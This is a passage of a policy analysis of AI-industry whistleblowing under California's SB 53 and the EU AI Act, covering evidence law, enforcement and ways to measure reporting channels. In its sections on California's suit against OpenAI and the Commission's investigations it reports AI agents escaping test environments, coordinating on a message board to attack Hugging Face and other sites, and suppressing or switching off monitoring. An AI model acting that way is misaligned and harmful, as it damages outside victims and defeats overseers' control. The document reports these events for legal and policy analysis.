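An engineer who reports her fear that an AI agent could shut down hospitals may be legally protected, but her report may lead to no action. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, but it does not penalise creating one. If her company has kept every promise in its framework and told the truth about it, the Attorney General has no clear power to act under SB 53.

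He should first check whether the framework really omits her concern. The framework has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. A general promise to keep agents under human control might cover the danger she describes, although a vague promise is hard to enforce.

The state could also use public nuisance law. A public nuisance is a harmful condition that affects a considerable number of people, and the state can ask a judge to end it without showing that the company broke a specific safety rule. But the engineer has only a forecast. Courts can act against a nuisance before it causes harm, but they are more cautious when the harm is uncertain, and the company would call her scenario speculation. Logs of agents leaving their assigned network would help the case more than her opinion about what they might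 do next.

The AI Office has clearer enforcement powers. If its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model's availability or have the provider withdraw it.

### Trade secrets

A developer can ask an authority to keep its trade secrets confidential, but it usually cannot withhold evidence of a violation just because the evidence contains them. In a California court, the judge can limit who sees a document and seal the record. SB 53 allows companies to remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but it does not give them that right when they answer a subpoena.

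The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives the whistleblower some protection. A person is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This should cover the evaluator if she describes the testing system to the Attorney General. It would not clearly cover the engineer, who suspects no violation, or a report to the AI Office, which is not an American authority. The immunity also does not expressly cover a claim that the employee broke her contract.

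### Lawyer-client privilege

A company holds the privilege over its confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and an employee cannot waive it by sending them to the state. Receiving these documents can even damage the state's case. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007) that lawyers who receive an opponent's obviously privileged document must stop reading and notify the other side, and it upheld the disqualification of lawyers who had used one. A single privileged memo from the employee could therefore lead to the disqualification of the state lawyers who know the case best. An authority that expects such documents should have a separate lawyer review the attachments first and remove any that are privileged.

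Attorney-client privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers, but not the facts they discuss. If the lawyers wrote a memo about whether the framework required the test, the Attorney General may never see it, but he can still ask whether anyone ran the test. The privilege does not apply if the company used its lawyers' help to commit a crime or fraud.

Legal privilege is narrower in the EU than in California. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice protects advice from independent lawyers but not from lawyers the company employs. If the Court applies the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could demand an in-house lawyer's memo that a Californian judge would keep from the Attorney General.

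### Documents taken without permission

American courts exclude some evidence the government obtained through an illegal search. The rule does not normally apply to a document an employee took on her own initiative, although it may if an official asked her to take it. A civil court could therefore admit the checklist even if she broke company policy by copying it.

The authority is still better off using the whistleblower's copy of the checklist as a guide and demanding the original from the company. The company can hardly claim that a document it handed over itself is a forgery, the original includes the full history of changes, and nobody has to explain in court how the state obtained it.

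### Anonymous statements in court

An authority can open an investigation based on an anonymous report, but it can seldom use the report as proof. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. One reason is that the other side cannot question the person who made the statement. If an anonymous reporter writes that a colleague said the test machines were busy, both the report and the colleague's remark raise a hearsay problem for the state.

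Company records are easier to use. A checklist or log that staff keep in the ordinary course of business can qualify for an exception to the hearsay rule if someone explains how the company made it. The manager's message is partly an instruction rather than a factual claim, so the state can use it to show what he decided and knew. The Attorney General can also question the head of evaluations and the release manager under oath, and their testimony may make the evaluator's unnecessary.

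The company may ask who tipped off the state. Section 1041 of California's Evidence Code allows a public body to keep an informant's identity secret if she reported a violation of law in confidence and secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. The section does not mention reports of dangers that break no law, so the engineer's identity would be harder to keep secret than the evaluator's. If the state needs a whistleblower as a witness, it cannot keep her anonymous from the company. The state should tell her this before building a case that depends on her.

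### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest so far to testing these powers. It followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

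Nothing in these accounts indicates that an insider's report started the investigation, and the attack was reason enough to open one. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico story, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the same two claims. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 to show that a business practice was unlawful, but the suit does not seek SB 53's own $1 million penalties.

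OES considered the attack below SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, but the Institute for Law & AI wrote that it was far from clear whether the breach triggered any of the incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. California could in principle have charged OpenAI with breaking the company's own safety framework instead. It would have needed to cite a particular clause and produce records of what staff did, the kind of evidence an insider could have pointed it to.

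California Attorney General Bonta comes close to such a charge in his complaint, alleging that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. But he makes the allegation in the introduction without naming a policy, and an internal policy is not necessarily part of the published framework.

Much of the evidence in the introduction came from OpenAI, including the count of more than 80 incidents. Boone notes that the complaint also uses OpenAI's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and its finding in research that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other facts concern outside victims, and *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists incidents at the software repository RubyGems,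 the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims that a party believes but has not yet proved.

Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI staff in the introduction, who warned that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Their warning supports his argument that the danger is serious, but it doesn't describe what happened in OpenAI's test environment.

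Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes depends much more on inside knowledge. If engineers saw the signs and executives ignored them, OpenAI knew about the danger, and its assurances of constant oversight look deliberately misleading. If everyone missed them, its monitoring was inadequate, but it may have believed what it told the public. Two employees reportedly warned executives, which would support the first version if the warnings were about these agents.

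A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the same attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the suit accuses the company of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control. Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties, so private plaintiffs have to rely on other laws. Their cases also raise the question of what OpenAI knew.

Bonta says that his subpoenas have produced little. According to the complaint, OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An employee could tell the state that a particular incident log exists, who maintains it and what the engineers call it. The state could then ask for that log by name, and OpenAI would find it harder to respond with only public material.

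OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. Its spokesperson pointed to the company's published reports on the attack and told reporters that it had notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and would continue to share information with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a good deal about one attack and still resist handing over its records of 80 others.

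The suit asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted only the 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single serious breach of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the judge counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and to change them, which would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

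Shopifreaks reports that OpenAI accepted binding security commitments when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, including a committee that reviews the safety of each model. He may be able to enforce these commitments too. An employee who knew that the committee had never reviewed a particular model could give him a case much like the evaluator's, based on a written promise and missing records.

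The nuisance claim matters most to whistleblowers whose companies have broken no specific rule. If the court accepts that unsafe testing can be a public nuisance, California's Attorney General will have a clearer way to act on their reports. But the claim rests on attacks that have already happened, so a victory would not settle whether he can act on a warning alone.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

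The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models. A formal investigation would not mean the Commission had found a violation. These reports do not attribute the plans to whistleblowers.

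The companies may rely on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. Article 55 offers a good counterargument, because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although a company can say that it never intended its agents to reach the real world.

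The details of each test may therefore decide whether the Commission has a case. One useful detail is whether the agents ran on a model customers were already using or on an experimental version the company never released. Staff who worked on the tests would know this, and they can tell the AI Office through its whistleblower tool before the Commission opens an investigation.

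## Judging whether a channel works

Neither the AI Office nor California's Attorney General appears to have published any figures on the reports they have received from AI company staff. The European Commission gives no numbers on its page for the EU tool, so outsiders cannot tell even roughly how many reports the AI Office has received.

Two of the Commission's older channels give a rough idea of how many reports to expect. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that the Commission received 20 whistleblower reports in 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The Commission's channel for competition cases has averaged about 100 messages a year since 2017. The Digital Markets Act is probably the closer comparison, because it also binds only a few companies.

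### California's first annual report

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report, beginning on January 1, 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about reports from covered employees. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, has a space for a link to the report, so the public should be able to read it too.

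He has to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security. But he could leave out much more without breaking the law:

- He only has to cover reports that he has reviewed. If 30 arrive and his staff read 10, the other 20 need not appear.
- He only has to cover reports from covered employees. A press officer or a contractor who reports a broken safety framework need not appear, and an anonymous caller who does not describe her job is hard to classify.
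- He does not have to state how quickly his staff responded, how many reports led to an inquiry, or whether any employer retaliated.

Even a bare total could reveal which developer the reports are about. If OpenAI is still the only publicly known large frontier developer, "two reports of broken safety frameworks" would practically identify it. The Attorney General could avoid this by giving one total for all subjects and describing in detail only how his office handled the reports.

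### What older programmes achieved

Economists have studied whistleblowing mostly in cases of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them and the SEC 7%. In health care, where an employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud but doesn't prove it, because health care differs from other industries in other ways too. The sample also contains only frauds that someone discovered.

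In a 2018 paper, Andrew Call and three co-authors compared US enforcement actions over false company accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators started proceedings sooner, companies and their employees paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. This may be partly because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds.

Wilde's 2017 paper examined how companies behaved after employees filed retaliation complaints against them with the US Department of Labor. For at least two years afterwards, these companies were less likely than similar companies to misstate their accounts. They knew that someone had complained, though, and an anonymous report that a company never hears about cannot deter it in the same way.

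*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases (the range reflects cases with too little information), and reporting harmed the person's career in 43 to 57%. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it.

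Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and contains only famous, successful cases. It therefore cannot show how often whistleblowers fail or how many people keep quiet. It probably also understates how often people seek anonymity. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers did, and two of them later lost it.

The SEC runs the best-documented reward programme. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. According to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the latest year, which ended in September. The year before, it paid just over $60 million to 48 people and received about 27,000 tips, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

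That is about one award for every 560 tips, but it is not a success rate, because the SEC usually pays years after it receives a tip. Annual awards are also a poor measure of current enforcement. They more than doubled in 2026, while the number of enforcement actions fell to 348, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

### What carries over to AI

The research on fraud is most relevant to false safety statements and broken safety frameworks. As with false financial accounts, a company has made a public claim, and its internal records show whether the claim is true. The research is much less relevant to dangers that break no law, because they lead to no penalty that an economist could measure. If a supervisor acts on a warning about an attack on hospitals and no attack follows, nobody may ever know whether the warning was right.

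Employees of AI companies also have fewer other employers to move to. An accountant who loses her job can apply to thousands of other firms, but someone who tests models for dangerous abilities may have ten possible employers, and many of their staff know each other. Small teams also weaken anonymity, because far fewer people know about a skipped test than about a bank's false accounts.

Many AI employees own shares in their company, so a report that delays a release could cost the reporter and all her colleagues money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) identifies this shared reward as a reason staff may censor themselves. Other industries also pay in shares, but seldom on this scale. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

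Speed also matters more in AI. In the cases where Beri and Baker could date the end of the wrongdoing, it typically lasted about three years. A regulator that takes six months to act can still stop a three-year fraud, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

### What AI company staff say

In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing shares. The 82% includes people who kept quiet about an exaggerated product demonstration, and "AI workers" is a much larger group than the staff of frontier developers, so the figure should not be read as the share of staff who have hidden a danger.

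Evidence on whether staff know and trust their reporting routes comes mainly from interviews. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using it. The conversations were held for a campaign, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

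None of this measures whether staff know about the regulators' channels. A survey by AIWI and Coventry University may help. It is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and covers disclosure channels and obstacles to speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report. The survey includes questions about small details that only insiders should know, to filter out impostors. But employees choose whether to take part, and those with a grievance may be more eager to answer.

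Companies may not welcome such research. AIWI told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*) that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. Supervisors would be harder to intimidate, which is a good reason for them to run these surveys themselves.

### Why counting reports misleads

A channel may receive only two reports a year because companies are behaving well or because their employees are too frightened to report. Similarly, a rise in reports could mean that companies are behaving worse or that employees have started to trust the channel.

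A few people can also distort the count of tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the SEC's roughly 25,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 of its 27,000 in 2025. The total rose by about 8%, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

AI chatbots may now also inflate the number of reports. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 54% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024 and believes that part of the rise came from AI tools recommending the office. Inquiries rose by only 19%. If chatbots start sending unhappy customers to the AI Office's whistleblower tool, the number of reports could double even if no more employees came forward.

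### Better measures

A supervisor could publish five figures that say more than the number of reports:

- **Share answered in time.** This is the proportion of reporters who receive a real answer, not an automatic receipt, by a published deadline. The AI Office already has deadlines to measure against, but California would have to set one first.
- **Share leading to an inquiry.** An inquiry could be a question to the company, a demand for records, or a referral that another authority took up. A very high share isn't necessarily good, because it may mean that only people with overwhelming proof dare to report.
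- **Time to first action.** This is the median number of days before the supervisor takes a step to check the facts. Reports that are still waiting must count too, or a supervisor could improve the figure by ignoring difficult cases.
- **Sources later identified.** A year after each report, the supervisor asks the reporter whether her employer found out. It can do this through an anonymous inbox, though some people will have stopped checking theirs. The employer may have found out in another way, so each case needs a closer look.
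- **Staff awareness.** An anonymous survey asks employees whether they know the channel exists, whether they would use it, and whether they saw anything in the past year that they thought they should report.

With only a few reports a year, these percentages will be unstable. If a supervisor receives five reports, one late answer lowers its on-time rate by 20 percentage points. The supervisor should also publish three-year totals, and give the raw numbers whenever they are large enough not to identify anyone.

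### Two channels with 20 reports each

Suppose two supervisors each oversee developers that together employ 4,000 people. Each supervisor receives 20 reports in a year, and every employee answers the survey.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 20 | 20 |
| Answered in time | 18 | 8 |
| Led to an inquiry | 6 | 10 |
| Median time to first action | 6 days | 75 days |
| Sources later identified | 0 | 3 |
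| Employees who know the channel exists | 80% | 25% |
| Employees who saw something they thought reportable | 40 | 400 |

Channel B probably leads to more inquiries because the few people who use it have unusually strong evidence. In the survey, ten times as many people under Channel B saw something worrying, yet the number of reports was no higher. Half of those reports led to an inquiry. A legislator who saw only the first three rows, without the survey results, might prefer Channel B.

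Several people may have seen the same violation, and one report can be enough. But even if ten employees witnessed each violation, Channel B's 400 witnesses saw about 40 violations, so with 20 reports, at least 20 went unreported. Channel A's 40 witnesses would have seen about four, and 20 reports could cover them all.

Channel B is also too slow for an employee like the evaluator, who has two days. Three of its 20 sources lost their anonymity, and their colleagues will probably remember that when they have something to report themselves. Channel A is clearly more useful to the public, although some of the difference comes from the companies its regulator oversees. Finding out how much Channel A's staff contribute to the difference would require following both channels for several years to see whether reporting changes when their service does.

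### A guaranteed anonymous channel in California

California could improve its channel fastest by giving employees an online inbox like the AI Office's, with a legal right to withhold their names. Suitable software exists, and New York's Attorney General accepts anonymous reports through her office's existing portal. An inbox would also record when each report arrived and when somebody answered it, giving the state two of the five measures with almost no extra work.

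A promise of anonymity could make employees careless, leading them to include identifying details they would have kept from a named official. The state should warn them about this on the form itself. It should also set deadlines for replying, because a channel that nobody answers is of little use. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* criticised California's expert working group for leaving out such deadlines.

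### Cover for contractors

The EU and New York already protect contractors, and at least one AI company covers them in its policy, according to answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that covering contractors and other outsiders could add costs, since developers might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. Those costs are a reason to extend internal channels slowly, but they hardly apply to reports to the Attorney General, whose hotline already takes contractors' calls.

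Trade secrets are a more serious concern. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets. An outside tester may work for three competing developers in a year, so her leak could do more damage than an employee's. But a law can protect her reports to the Attorney General without protecting anything she tells a competitor. California should restore the protection for contractors that legislators removed from SB 53.

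The law would still be difficult to enforce. Companies often let short contracts expire for ordinary reasons, and a tester would struggle to prove that hers would have been renewed if she had said nothing. The law would help her most when a company cancels a contract early or withdraws a renewal it has already offered.

### Larger penalties for retaliation

Even if California raised the maximum penalty from $10,000 to $1 million, it would be only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue would deter the biggest companies better. Luskin points out that SB 53 also does not spell out compensation, back pay or punitive damages, and she expects the omission to cause further litigation.

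A larger penalty deters retaliation only if someone can prove it, and the insider who expected "subtle" consequences was describing conduct that courts rarely punish. A manager who gives an engineer dull projects for a year can always find another explanation. Higher penalties would therefore mostly prevent open retaliation, such as firing someone a week after she calls the hotline, which is still worth preventing. They might also make a company hesitate to dismiss an employee who leaked dangerous information, but this problem is manageable because a company with good records can defend a justified dismissal.

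### Cash rewards

California's privacy regulator sponsored a state bill that would pay people who report violations of privacy law 15 to 33% of the money collected (CalPrivacy, 2026). New York City's Council has considered a similar scheme for AI. Besides the health care figures, supporters can point to a review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, which found that rewards make people more likely to report.

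Under SB 53's present penalties, rewards would achieve little. At the SEC's top rate of 30%, the maximum penalty of $1 million would produce an award of $300,000, far less than the shares Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk. If California also copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, a whistleblower who reported a single violation would receive nothing. Awards could be much larger in the EU, where a €600 million fine would produce €60 million to €180 million at the SEC's rates.

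Rewards could also encourage people to wait. If the evaluator reports the missing test before the release and the company then runs it, the regulator may not impose a fine, and she would get no award. If she waits until the company has released the model and lied about the test, she could be paid for two violations. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025, but a reduced award is worth more than none.

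Beri and Baker accept that rewards attract false reports, but argue that these do little harm if the office rarely acts on them. Screening them out requires enough staff, and the AI Office has three people receiving reports. Beri and Baker also say the experimental evidence conflicts on whether money could weaken people's moral motives.

Rewards are also uncertain. The SEC rejected all 24 award claims it decided in the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but paid out more than $158 million over the full year. Employees deciding whether to report cannot count on an award. A supervisor should raise its penalties and hire enough staff before it offers rewards, and any reward scheme should pay a fixed sum for a report that prevents a violation.

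### Independent advice before filing

Someone who is unsure whether a concern qualifies needs advice before reporting it. AIWI publishes a guide to the EU tool, but employees have to find it themselves. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower office could include an advice body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

An official opinion could hurt the engineer. If an adviser wrongly tells her that her fear about hospitals is unreasonable, she may not report it. If she reports it anyway and her company dismisses her, its lawyers could use the opinion to argue that she lacked reasonable cause. The adviser should therefore be independent of the supervisor and bound by professional secrecy, so that the company cannot obtain the advice. The state could do this by paying for a few hours with a lawyer of the employee's choice. At $500 an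 hour, four hours each for 100 people a year would cost $200,000, a fifth of the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.
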